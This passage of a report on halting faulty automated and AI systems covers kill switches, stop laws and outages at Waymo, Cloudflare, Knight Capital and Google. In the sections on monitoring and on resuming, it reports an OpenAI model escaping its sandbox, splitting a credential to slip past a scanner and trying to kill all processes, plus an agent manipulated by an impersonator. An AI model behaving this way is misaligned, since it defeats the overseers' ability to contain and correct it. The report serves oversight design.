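This gives *p* > 1/9, or about 11%. Staff who wait until a fault seems more likely than not will therefore wait too long. The threshold is even lower when a missed fault could do much more damage than a pause, as in a test of a model that can hack.

Stopping by default also requires a fairly reliable alarm. Suppose the refund system has four real faults a year. A threshold of eight errors also produces about 58 false alarms a year, so only about one alarm in 15 is real, which is below the 11% break-even point. The retailer could reasonably keep paying refunds while someone checks the alarm, as long as someone is available to check. With a threshold of ten, there are only two or three false alarms a year and about three alarms in five are real, so the retailer should halt first and investigate afterwards.

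To make its alerts reliable without examining everything in depth, OpenAI uses simple detectors that inspect every token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. The company also says the system would have paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, though it made that judgement in hindsight. The August announcement gives no false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot tell how many needless pauses the rule will cause.

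The rule still depends on people to carry out the pause. If the retailer adopted it and nobody answered a page at eight in the evening, the faulty refund system could run until morning and lose $72,000. If the system halted automatically after 30 minutes without a response, it would lose about $3,000 after the page. OpenAI is working on software that would end a test if the staff it paged did not respond quickly. OpenAI is also developing a way to halt all tests of one type, or all tests that use a particular agent, across the company.

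### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez tried to measure how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm, and what is missing when nobody does. The study uses the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately read the reports on 1,400 incidents and answered the same questions about each. Perez set the rules for settling disagreements in advance and decided many of the difficult cases personally. Perez then excluded 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, which left 1,213.

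| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| **No stop** | **972** |
| A stop was available but nobody used it | 340 |
| The technology existed but nobody had the authority to require a stop | 506 |
| The technology to stop the system was missing | 126 |
| **Stopped** | **241** |
| By a decision of the company or another private body | 76 |
| By a government or regulator's order | 58 |
| By a court | 41 |
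| By a platform or infrastructure provider | 34 |
| By a technical cutoff built into the system | 32 |

Perez counted a stop only if it interrupted the harm. If a company withdrew a robot or program after the damage was complete, that did not count.

The large number of cases without authority is weak evidence about systems like the refund agent. Many of the cases concern deepfakes and other AI-generated content, which automatically counted as a legal problem under the coding rules when it spread through online platforms. Perez classed only 120 of the incidents as agentic, meaning the system pursued a goal over several steps with little supervision. Those 120 include robots and self-driving cars as well as software.

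Of those 120 systems, 38 were stopped. Of the other 82, 30 lacked the technology for a stop, and in five cases nobody had the authority to order one. That leaves 47 in which a stop was available and nobody used it. This was the most common failure for systems that act on their own, and better triggers and clearer authority might correct it.

These figures are approximate. Before Perez settled their disagreements, the two models agreed in 91% of cases on whether AI was central to the harm, in 80% on what had stopped the system, and in only 60% on whether a stop would have been feasible. The 60% matters most here because that question distinguishes an unused stop from a missing one. The models also agreed less often on how autonomous a system was than on what had stopped it. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which both models had agreed and changed five, so agreement did not guarantee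 a correct answer.

The database is biased because it records only incidents that became public. If a trigger halts a refund system after four minutes and $400 of losses, the incident will probably never be reported in the news. The study therefore cannot show that operators fail to stop 80% of faulty systems, and it probably understates how often built-in cutoffs work.

### Legal duties to be able to stop

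Perez also surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of those provide for stopping a system in operation: the EU's AI Act, a Korean law on digital services and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Vietnamese agencies can require a company to suspend a system after a serious incident. None of the 40 documents fully explains how to coordinate a stop or when the system may resume.

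Financial regulators have more specific rules, written for trading software. The table sets some of them beside the main provisions on AI.

| Provision | Who must be able to stop something | What they must be able to stop | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The person overseeing a high-risk system | The system, through a stop button or similar control | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
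| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The organisation using a high-risk system | Its own use of the system | Binding from the same dates |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, MANAGE 2.4 | The people to whom an organisation assigns the task | An AI system that performs outside its intended use | Voluntary |
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | US brokers with access to a market | Orders that exceed preset limits, before they reach the market | Binding |
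| RTS 6, Article 12 | EU investment firms that trade by algorithm | Any or all of their unexecuted orders | Binding |

Article 14 of the AI Act makes the provider, usually the company that developed the system, responsible for supplying the stop button. The system must also come to a halt in a safe state, a term the Act does not define. Under Article 26(5), the organisation using the system must suspend its use if it has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the provider's instructions. Perez criticises this arrangement because the organisation has to judge the risk with no independent means of finding it. No public authority has the power to press the stop button itself.

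Neither duty applies yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act containing both articles. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. An ordinary refund system is probably not high-risk under the Act, so the retailer would have neither duty.

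The NIST framework, published by the US standards agency, is voluntary and applies to any kind of AI system. Its subcategory MANAGE 2.4 calls for working mechanisms to override, disengage or deactivate a system, and for people who know they are responsible for using them. That would be a sensible minimum for the retailer.

SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to reject orders that exceed credit or capital limits, look like mistakes in price or size, or appear to be duplicates, though it does not mention a kill switch. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, so a customer whose trading program has gone wrong cannot switch them off. The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, which lost hundreds of millions of dollars to faulty trading software in 2012.

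RTS 6 requires something closer to a true halt. A firm must be able to cancel its unexecuted orders immediately on every trading venue, though this kill function cannot reverse a completed trade. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client behind each order. Its compliance staff must either have direct access to the kill function or be able at all times to contact someone who does. Monitoring alerts must arrive within five seconds of the event.

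### The AI Kill Switch Act

No American law written for AI gives the government power to halt a running system. In June 2026, the government used an export-control order to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a bill that would create a dedicated power to order a halt. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January.

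The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off some or all users, and shut the system down. The bill would not cover the retailer, but it might cover the company that supplies its model.

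Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a stop only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Unintended conduct by the AI would count if it killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in economic damage. Sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding actions from a monitor or escaping the operator's control would count even if no damage had occurred. The definition excludes structured testing, so it is unclear whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test.

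A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. A company that received an order would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to reply. The order would stay in force in the meantime.

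## When stopping does harm, and when the switch itself fails

Stopping a working system at the wrong moment can do more damage than letting it run. The switch can also fail, because it is usually software too. Operators therefore have to decide how a system should stop and check in advance whether the switch works.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Schneider Electric calls category 0 an uncontrolled stop, because it cuts the power at once and leaves the machine to coast to rest. Category 1 is a controlled stop that keeps the motors powered while they bring the machine to a standstill, then cuts the power. Category 2 is also controlled, but the power stays on afterwards. A heavy saw blade can spin for a long time without power, so braking it first is often quicker and safer.

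The categories have close counterparts in software.

| Category | What happens to the machine | Software counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power immediately | The operator kills the program and withdraws its credentials |
| 1 | It stops under control, then loses power | The program takes no new work, finishes or undoes its current work, and then loses its credentials |
| 2 | It stops under control and keeps its power | The execution boundary blocks every action, but the program keeps running with its credentials |

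*Stop Category*, a guide from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, describes category 2 as unsuitable for emergencies. A machine that still has power can start moving again, and a program that still has valid credentials can act again if the block at the boundary fails. An operator who suspects an intruder should prefer category 0, since an orderly shutdown relies on the program the intruder may control.

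The standard for emergency stops, EN ISO 13850, allows two categories of stop. Safety engineers Bumpus and O'Donovan explain that the manufacturer should choose between them from a risk assessment while designing the machine. Software teams could also choose in advance, because someone responding to a fault at night will have little time to work out which kind of stop the system can survive.

Even an escalator needs more than one kind of stop. Perez describes a "glide stop" that brings an escalator gently to rest within 60 inches in ordinary use, whereas the emergency button stops it at once and can throw riders off their feet. Washington's transit authority did not publicise the buttons because it worried that pranksters would cause falls. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider whose clothing it had caught.

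### Half-finished work

Suppose each refund takes six seconds. The system asks the provider to pay, waits for confirmation and then marks the claim as refunded. At 20 refunds a minute, two are in progress at any moment. If the operator kills the program, the provider may have paid both customers while the retailer's records still show two open claims. Staff working through the backlog could then pay them again, at a cost of $100.

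A category 1 stop would let the two refunds finish. At the 10% error rate during the fault, the expected loss is 2 × 0.10 × $50 = $10, so the controlled stop is cheaper. That result depends on how much work is treated as current. If the program had to finish a batch of 100 claims before stopping, the expected loss would be $500.

The program could instead record each refund before sending it, but a kill between the two steps would then leave a customer unpaid and the refund recorded as sent. A better protection is to give every payment a unique reference number, so that the provider can reject duplicates and staff can ask what happened to a particular payment. Databases avoid half-finished updates by grouping changes into transactions that take effect completely or not at all, but a database cannot take back money that an outside provider has already sent.

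The refund system is in a safe state when no payment is half-finished and staff are handling new claims. Some systems have no safe state to fall back on. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent would not restart the plants, and people could be without water for days while the plants recover.

### The San Francisco power cut

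A car that is safe when stopped in a parking space is dangerous when stopped in the middle of an intersection. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Fortune (2025) reports that some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

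Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before going. The worker advises the car but does not drive it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in confirmation requests created a backlog that delayed the answers.

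A modest overload is enough to cause long delays. Suppose the remote team can answer ten requests a minute and normally receives eight. If requests rise to 15 a minute, the backlog grows by five a minute. After an hour 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait half an hour. (These numbers are invented. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote operators it has for each car.)

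During a December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo robotaxis stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times, according to company data that city officials cited at a hearing (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, says people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

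According to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), Waymo did not pause its service until 6 pm. The company had said at 4 pm that it was still carrying passengers, and at 5:46 pm the mayor texted its chief executive that a Waymo car was blocking a fire truck.

The pause ended new trips but left the cars on the streets. Waymo told them to pull over and park, and then brought them back to its depots in waves. Freezing every car where it stood would have made the blockage worse. A fleet of cars needs a category 1 stop, in which the cars keep driving until they reach somewhere they can safely stay.

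Waymo can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without asking for help. This removes the surge in requests, but also a check the company added out of caution when its fleet was smaller. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote staff for such emergencies. The engineer Philip Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. Both views appear in a Reuters report published by Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

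Waymo's remedy applies only to power cuts. In November 2026 the company paused its San Francisco service again, this time because cars had become stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

### Cloudflare's kill switch

Cloudflare runs a network of servers that stand between websites and their visitors and filter out attacks. On 5 December 2025 its engineers used a kill switch on an internal testing tool, which took down a large part of the network.

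Cloudflare's engineers had been working on a protection against a serious flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. It required the company's servers to examine up to one megabyte of each incoming request instead of 128 kilobytes. During the gradual release of this change, the engineers noticed that their testing tool could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, and it had no effect on customers, so they turned it off through a separate configuration system that changes every server within seconds.

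Cloudflare's filter applies lists of rules. Most rules block a request, log it or let it skip other checks, but an "execute" rule runs another list of rules. The testing tool used an execute rule to try out new rules on live traffic before customers received them, a form of evaluation-only mode. Cloudflare had often used the kill switch on misbehaving rules, and the engineers followed the standard procedure, but nobody had ever used the switch on an execute rule (Cloudflare, 2025).

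In simplified form, the faulty code did this:

```
for each rule in the list:
    if the kill switch covers the rule:
        skip it                       # leaves no result
    else:
        run it and keep the result

for each rule in the list:
    if the rule's type is "execute":
        open its result               # error if there is none
```

The first half worked correctly and skipped the testing rules. The second half was written as if every execute rule had produced a result. When the program tried to open a result that did not exist, it crashed, and the server sent the visitor an error page. A one-line check that the result existed would have prevented this. The fault had been in the code for years without causing trouble, because until that day every execute rule had run.

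The change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network within a minute. Automatic alerts followed at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and service was back to normal a minute later. The outage lasted about 25 minutes. It affected customers who were on an older version of the server software and used Cloudflare's standard set of rules, a group that accounted for about 28% of the HTTP traffic Cloudflare serves. If the engineers had first sent the change to 1% of servers, about 0.3% of traffic would have failed.

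On 18 November, another change that spread to the whole network had caused a longer outage, and Cloudflare had begun to build safeguards but had not finished them. InfoQ (2026) describes the resulting programme, "Code Orange: Fail Small".

Cloudflare says it completed the work in 2026. Most configuration changes, including control flags like the one in the December outage, now go out gradually through a new system called Snapstone. It monitors each change as it spreads and automatically reverses it if problems appear. A server that receives settings it cannot read keeps the last ones that worked. Cloudflare also releases some changes to its free customers first.

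The company also had to fix how its engineers reach their own tools. They log in through Cloudflare's security products, so a network outage could lock them out of the systems they need to repair it. Only a handful of people had emergency access, and it covered few tools. Cloudflare created backup ways to log in to 18 important services and tested them on 7 April 2026 in a drill with more than 200 staff.

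Cloudflare says these measures would have prevented both outages. That is plausible for the December fault, which would have shown up on the first few servers. Gradual release is less certain to catch a fault that appears only under unusual conditions.

### Should an emergency switch be fast?

A halt has to spread quickly to limit the damage from a fault, but the switch's rapid spread made the December outage so large. Engineers disagree about whether spreading too slowly or too quickly is the greater danger.

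*When Red Buttons Arent Enough* (Congdon, 2025) argues that changing every server at once is always much riskier than making the same change gradually, even if a flag can turn it off. *Cloudflare's latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes* (Gergely) lists large outages at Meta, Datadog and Google that began with a change reaching many machines at nearly the same time. A switch can also be flipped by accident. In May 2025, a configuration change at Google Cloud mistakenly disabled a feature flag, and customers had problems for almost nine hours (Google Cloud, 2025).

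The main argument for speed is that a fault keeps doing harm while the halt spreads. Google's outage of June 2025 began when a policy change reached its regions within seconds and crashed the software that read it. TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* reports that engineers found the cause within ten minutes but needed about 25 to get their "red button" ready. A faster switch would have been better in that incident. Speed also helped at Cloudflare, because the system that spread the fault in a minute spread the repair just as quickly.

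Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) strongly favours kill switches, because complex systems fail in unexpected ways and operators need many ways to change how those systems behave. But every safety feature adds complexity, which can introduce new faults, and both acting and waiting carry risk.

The refund example roughly illustrates the balance. Suppose the retailer halts 5% of its workers, waits two minutes to see whether anything breaks, halts half of them, waits two more minutes and then halts the rest.

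- First two minutes: 2 × 0.95 × $100 = $190
- Next two minutes: 2 × 0.50 × $100 = $100
- Extra loss compared with an instant halt: $290

Suppose a fault in the switch could take down the whole online shop, at a cost of $30,000. The gradual halt is worth the delay if the chance of such a fault is above about 1%. If the refund system were losing $2,000 a minute, the delay would cost $5,800, and the chance would have to be above 19%.

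The answer therefore depends on how urgent the halt is and how well the operator knows the switch. Cloudflare's testing tool was harming nobody, so the engineers gained nothing from turning it off everywhere within seconds. A company could send routine changes through a gradual system and keep the instant one for emergencies. But people would then rarely use the instant system, so its faults could stay hidden until an emergency. Regular drills can reduce this problem.

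Keeping the emergency switch simple also helps. A check that holds all payments at the point of execution does the same thing whatever the fault. Cloudflare's switch removed one part from the middle of a larger program, and the rest of the program had to run without it. The retailer can release the code for its switch gradually, months before anyone needs it, and then safely let the flag spread at once.

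Gradual release has drawbacks for smaller companies too. Gergely points out that it takes a lot of work to build and slows down every later change, so it makes little sense for a young product that few people depend on.

### Knight Capital

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how 45 minutes of faulty trading in 2012 cost the American trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

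Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' large orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. SMARS still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. If Power Peg had run after that, it would not have stopped when the order was complete.

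In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The developers reused the flag that had once switched on an old function, Power Peg, which they intended to delete at the same time. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. As a result, the flag started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

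Knight had a warning on 1 August. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The eighth server then began sending orders continuously. SMARS made more than four million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders.

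Senior staff soon saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. The account had a $2 million limit, but it was not connected to any control that could block orders. Knight also had no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned, and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading.

While looking for the cause, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Orders were still arriving with the flag set, so those servers started Power Peg too. Reverting to an earlier version is often a good repair, but it doesn't halt the system, and it works only if the earlier version can safely handle the data now arriving. Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the orders even before anyone understood the cause.

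Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute during the faulty trading. At that rate, the four-minute gradual halt in the refund example would have cost about $30 million, so the firm would have needed an instant halt. Even an instant halt would not have made the firm safe. When the orders stopped, Knight still had to get rid of unwanted bets of about $3.5 billion on some shares rising and $3.15 billion on others falling. The SEC (2013) also fined the firm $12 million.

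### When to fail closed and when to fail open

When a system loses one of its controls, it can block actions (fail closed) or allow them (fail open). The right choice depends on whether wrongly blocking or wrongly allowing an action does more harm, and on which mistake is easier to correct.

| System | When the control fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that can delete a database | Fail closed | Nobody may be able to restore the data |
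| The refund system | Fail closed after a short delay | A late refund is easier to correct than a wrong one |
| A filter that looks for bots on a website | Use the last working settings, then fail open | Some unwanted traffic does less harm than losing the site |
| A driverless car that loses its remote staff | Continue under cautious rules, or pull over | Both stopping in the road and ignoring the problem are dangerous |

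Cloudflare follows the third pattern for many of its services. In the December outage, an error in one part of the filter blocked every request, so its servers in effect failed closed by accident. The company now decides for each possible failure whether a reduced service is better than none.

For refunds, the earlier estimate makes an hour's halt worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is above 11%. If the system loses contact with the flag store because of an unrelated network problem, the chance is much lower than that, and failing open would be cheaper on average. But a single bad update could both corrupt the refund policy and break the connection. Failing open also puts no limit on the loss if a much larger fault occurs during the outage.

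Letting workers continue for a few seconds before they block is still a sensible compromise, but the retailer should not rely on the last known setting for much longer. Using an old setting works well for a list of filter rules, which is probably still good an hour later, but a worker's last known halt flag may be "running" because the worker missed the order to stop.

The risk of attack makes it harder to choose between failing open and failing closed. A thief can get past a payment check that fails open by breaking it, while a vandal can break one that fails closed to stop all refunds. Attackers do target safety systems. Perez recounts that in 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers designed it to reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down safely, and it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

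### Testing a halt

A halt that has worked before can still fail on a new type of action, as Cloudflare's switch did after working many times on other types of rule. Operators should therefore test the halt on every type of action the system can take. The retailer might test four types of action (cash refunds, store credit, address changes and emails to customers) in each of four conditions (idle, halfway through an action, waiting for approval and retrying a failed call), for a total of 16 tests.

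The test has to run the code that an emergency would use. Google released the software behind its June 2025 outage region by region, but the faulty part never ran during the release because only a certain kind of policy change could trigger it, according to the company's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025). Similarly, a test that sets the halt flag while no refunds are waiting would reveal little about what happens to a full queue.

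Heavy load can expose other weaknesses. Knight's monitoring tool fell behind and gave inaccurate reports when trading was busy. In San Francisco, the power cut also overwhelmed Waymo's phone lines. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, summarising an investigation by Fast Company, says emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the line. The retailer could test for such weaknesses by feeding its system several times the usual 20 claims a minute, ordering a halt and counting the payments that still go out. Staff should also try to reach the person on call by the route they would use in a real emergency.

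Staff should run some tests with the normal login system off, so that they have to use the backup route. Otherwise, the person on call may discover during an outage that the halt button is behind a login page that won't load. Backup access needs its own protection, because anyone who can use it can stop the business. The switch should reject orders from people without authority. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

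Most of this testing can happen on a copy of the system, but a copy may differ from the live service in ways that matter. At $1,200 an hour in extra staff work, a five-minute halt of the live refund system costs about $100. Monthly tests would cost $1,200 a year, less than the retailer would lose in 15 minutes if the switch failed and the fault continued. The first live test should cover only a few workers, at a quiet time, with staff ready to take over the claims.

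A year of successful monthly tests is limited evidence that the switch works, because a switch that failed 22% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 12. Repeating the easiest test every month also leaves other actions untested. The retailer will learn more by changing the action, the load and the person who orders the halt each time.

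## Releasing a halt and resuming operation

After a halt, the operator has to decide when and how to restart the system. Restarting too early can bring the fault back, and restarting everything at once can overload systems that were healthy before the halt.

### Reset and restart

An emergency stop button on a machine locks in place when someone presses it. Under ISO 13850, the stop stays in force until a person deliberately resets that same button. Resetting the button must not start the machine, which moves only after someone also uses a separate start control. Without this rule, a worker who twisted the button loose could set a press moving while a colleague's hands were inside it.

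An automated decision system needs the same two steps. Releasing the halt clears the flag, and a separate start order then puts the system into a state the operator has chosen, such as partly enabled. If clearing the flag also restarted the system, every worker would resume at full speed with whatever settings it had when it stopped.

The halt also has to stay in effect after a reboot. Suppose the retailer halts the faulty refund system in the evening but keeps the flag only in the workers' memory. At 3 am a routine update restarts the servers, the workers find no flag, and refunds go out until staff arrive at 8 am, at a cost of $30,000. The retailer can prevent this by saving the flag to disk and having each worker read it before its first action. A worker that finds no flag should treat its absence as a halt.

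A worker does not need a start order after a short network fault. If it blocks payments for ten seconds because it cannot read the flag, and then reads "running", it can resume payments, since nobody ordered a halt. Staff who had to approve a restart after every such interruption would soon approve restarts without looking.

### Holds by several parties

Several people often work on a large machine at once, and any of them could be hurt if it starts. Under the US workplace safety rule 29 CFR 1910.147, each worker in the group attaches a personal lock to the device that keeps the power off, or to a box containing that device's key, and removes the lock when their own work is done. The power cannot return until the last lock is gone.

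Normally only the worker who attached a lock may take it off. If that worker has gone home, the employer can remove it, but must first check that the worker is not on site and make reasonable efforts to contact them. Before the worker starts work there again, the employer must also make sure they know the lock was removed.

The retailer should keep a list of holds rather than a single halt flag, and allow a start only when the list is empty. Suppose the finance team halts refunds because of the errors, and the security team then suspects that an intruder changed the policy file. With a single flag, finance could restore the file and clear the flag, which would put the system back in service while the intruder may still have access.

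| Who placed the hold | Why | When they would lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Refunds are going to the wrong customers | The repaired system decides the failed claims correctly |
| Security | An intruder may have changed the policy file | They know who changed it and have replaced any stolen credentials |
| Payment provider | Its queue contains disputed payments | Both companies agree on what happened to each payment |

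A monitoring program can place a hold too, but a person should lift it. Holds should not expire automatically, because the system would then restart even if people had forgotten to finish the investigation. If the person responsible is away, a named deputy can take over the hold after trying to reach them, much as the workplace rule provides.

### What to know before release

Before releasing a halt, an operator needs answers to at least four questions.

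| Question | Answer the retailer needs |
|---|---|
| What caused the fault? | Which update changed the refund policy, and how it got past the usual checks |
| What has changed since? | What staff repaired, and the evidence that the repair works |
| What happened to unfinished actions? | Whether the provider paid, rejected or cancelled each of the 40 payments in its queue |
| Who signs? | A named manager who answers for the refunds, advised by someone who did not write the repair |

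The cause is often the hardest thing to establish, and operators may be tempted to restart once the symptoms have gone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company resumed its hacking evaluations in July before it understood the wider implications of what its agents had been doing, and that the larger incident followed.

One way to test a repair is to repeat the cases that went wrong. OpenAI did this after pausing internal use of a model designed to work alone for long periods. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model had spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, a restricted test environment, so that it could post results to a public website. In another task, it had split a credential in two to get it past a security scanner.

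OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of a model's actions and can pause the session. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

That judgement looks generous in one case, where the model issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill on its machine. The command did no harm only because it timed out. OpenAI also points out that a model may not repeat its earlier behaviour in a replay. If the refund system uses a language model, the retailer should therefore run each failed claim several times. It should also include claims that the system decided correctly, because a repair that made the system refuse every refund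 would pass a test made up only of wrongly paid claims.

The break-even point for ordering a halt also applies to releasing one, so restarting fully is cheaper than halting for another hour only if the chance that the fault remains is below about 11%. A restart at low exposure risks less money, so the retailer can try one when it is less sure the fault is gone.

### The backlog

Claims continue to arrive during a halt. Suppose the refund system is halted for three hours at night, when no staff can take over, and can process 1,500 claims an hour after it restarts.

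- Claims waiting at the restart: 3 × 1,200 = 3,600
- Spare capacity: 1,500 − 1,200 = 300 an hour
- Time to clear the backlog: 3,600 ÷ 300 = 12 hours

Each hour of halt takes four hours to make up. Staff who could process another 600 claims an hour would cut the 12 hours to four. The order in which the system takes claims also affects how long customers wait. If it takes the oldest first, someone who applies just after the restart waits nearly two and a half hours. If it takes the newest first, new customers get a quick answer, but some of those already waiting will wait 15 hours in total.

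An operator can discard the waiting work, decide it again or replay it.

| Treatment | What happens | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Discard | The system drops the waiting items | Actions that have lost their purpose, such as rerouting traffic around a jam that has cleared |
| Decide again | The system reads current data and makes a new decision | Cases that still matter but may have changed, such as refund claims |
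| Replay | The system carries out its earlier decisions | Decisions that are known to be sound and do not go out of date, such as entries in a log |

Replaying queued decisions is dangerous if the decisions were faulty. A halt at the execution boundary lets the program keep making decisions, so the queue may hold 3,600 from the faulty policy. Carrying them out would produce 360 errors and cost $18,000. If the repaired system decides the same claims again, it will make about 36 errors, costing $1,800. The system should also check each claim's reference number, because staff may already have paid some claims by hand. Customers who got no answer may have applied twice, and if 600 of the 3,600 claims are duplicates, discarding them shortens the recovery from 12 hours to 10.

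Working through a backlog can also set off the fault triggers when nothing is wrong. At 1,500 decisions an hour, a healthy system pays out about $50,750 an hour, more than the $46,000 it paid at normal speed during the fault, so a spending limit set for ordinary hours could halt it again. The retailer could raise that limit for the 12 hours and rely on the error count, which works at any speed. A failed repair would also cost more per minute than the original fault, $125 instead of $100.

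Restarting cautiously therefore conflicts with clearing the queue. At half speed the refund system would process 750 claims an hour while 1,200 arrived, so the backlog would grow by 450 an hour. The retailer needs staff to process the excess claims until it trusts the repair, or it has to tell customers to expect a delay.

### Trial restarts with a circuit breaker

The circuit breaker, which Michael Nygard popularised in the 2007 book *Release It!*, is a standard software engineering algorithm for trial restarts. It has three states. When closed, it lets actions through and counts failures. After too many failures, it opens and blocks every action for a set time. It then becomes half-open and lets a few actions through as a trial.

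```
before each action:
    if the breaker is open and the waiting time has passed:
        make it half-open and begin a trial
    if the breaker is open, or the trial has used its quota:
        hold the action
    else:
        carry out the action and record the result

after each result:
    if closed and recent failures exceed the limit:
        open the breaker and start the waiting time
    if half-open and the trial fails:
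        open the breaker and double the waiting time
    if half-open and the trial succeeds:
        close the breaker and reset the waiting time
```

The names come from electricity, where current flows through a closed circuit. A closed breaker therefore allows actions, but a control that fails closed blocks them.

The pattern works well when a service the program depends on is temporarily down. If the payment provider stops responding, the refund system's breaker opens and keeps the system from sending thousands of useless requests. The system tries again after 30 seconds, then a minute, then two, and resumes automatically once the provider responds.

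An ordinary breaker would not have helped with the refund fault, because the provider reports every wrong payment as a success. The retailer could make the breaker count wrong refunds as failures. But waiting does not repair a policy file, so a person should order the trial to begin after a fault of this kind.

The trial has to be long enough to tell a repaired system from a faulty one. If staff check 20 decisions and allow no errors, the faulty system would pass 12% of the time, and a repaired system with the normal 1% error rate would fail 18% of the time. If they check 100 decisions and allow up to three errors, the faulty system would pass less than 1% of the time and the repaired one about 98%. The longer trial costs about $500 if the repair has failed.

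### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Workers that fail at the same time tend to retry at the same time. If several hundred of them each wait exactly 30 seconds, the service they depend on gets several hundred requests at once and may fail again. The usual remedy is randomised exponential backoff, in which each worker doubles its maximum wait after every failure and retries at a random moment within that limit.

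Google's outage of June 2025 shows what can happen when new code is not enabled in stages. The program that failed, Service Control, checks requests against policies such as customers' quotas. On 29 May Google installed new code for these checks, and at about 10:45 am Pacific time on 12 June someone added a policy with blank fields, which the new code could not handle. According to Google's report, quoted in Willison (2025), this sent the program into a loop of crashing and restarting in every region. Google had not put the new code behind a feature flag, which would have let engineers turn it on in one region first.

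Google's account of the response, reposted by Ventrata, a company affected by the outage, says engineers took about 25 minutes to prepare the "red button", which turned off the part of the program that read the faulty policy. The red button had reached all regions 40 minutes into the outage, and the smaller regions began to recover first.

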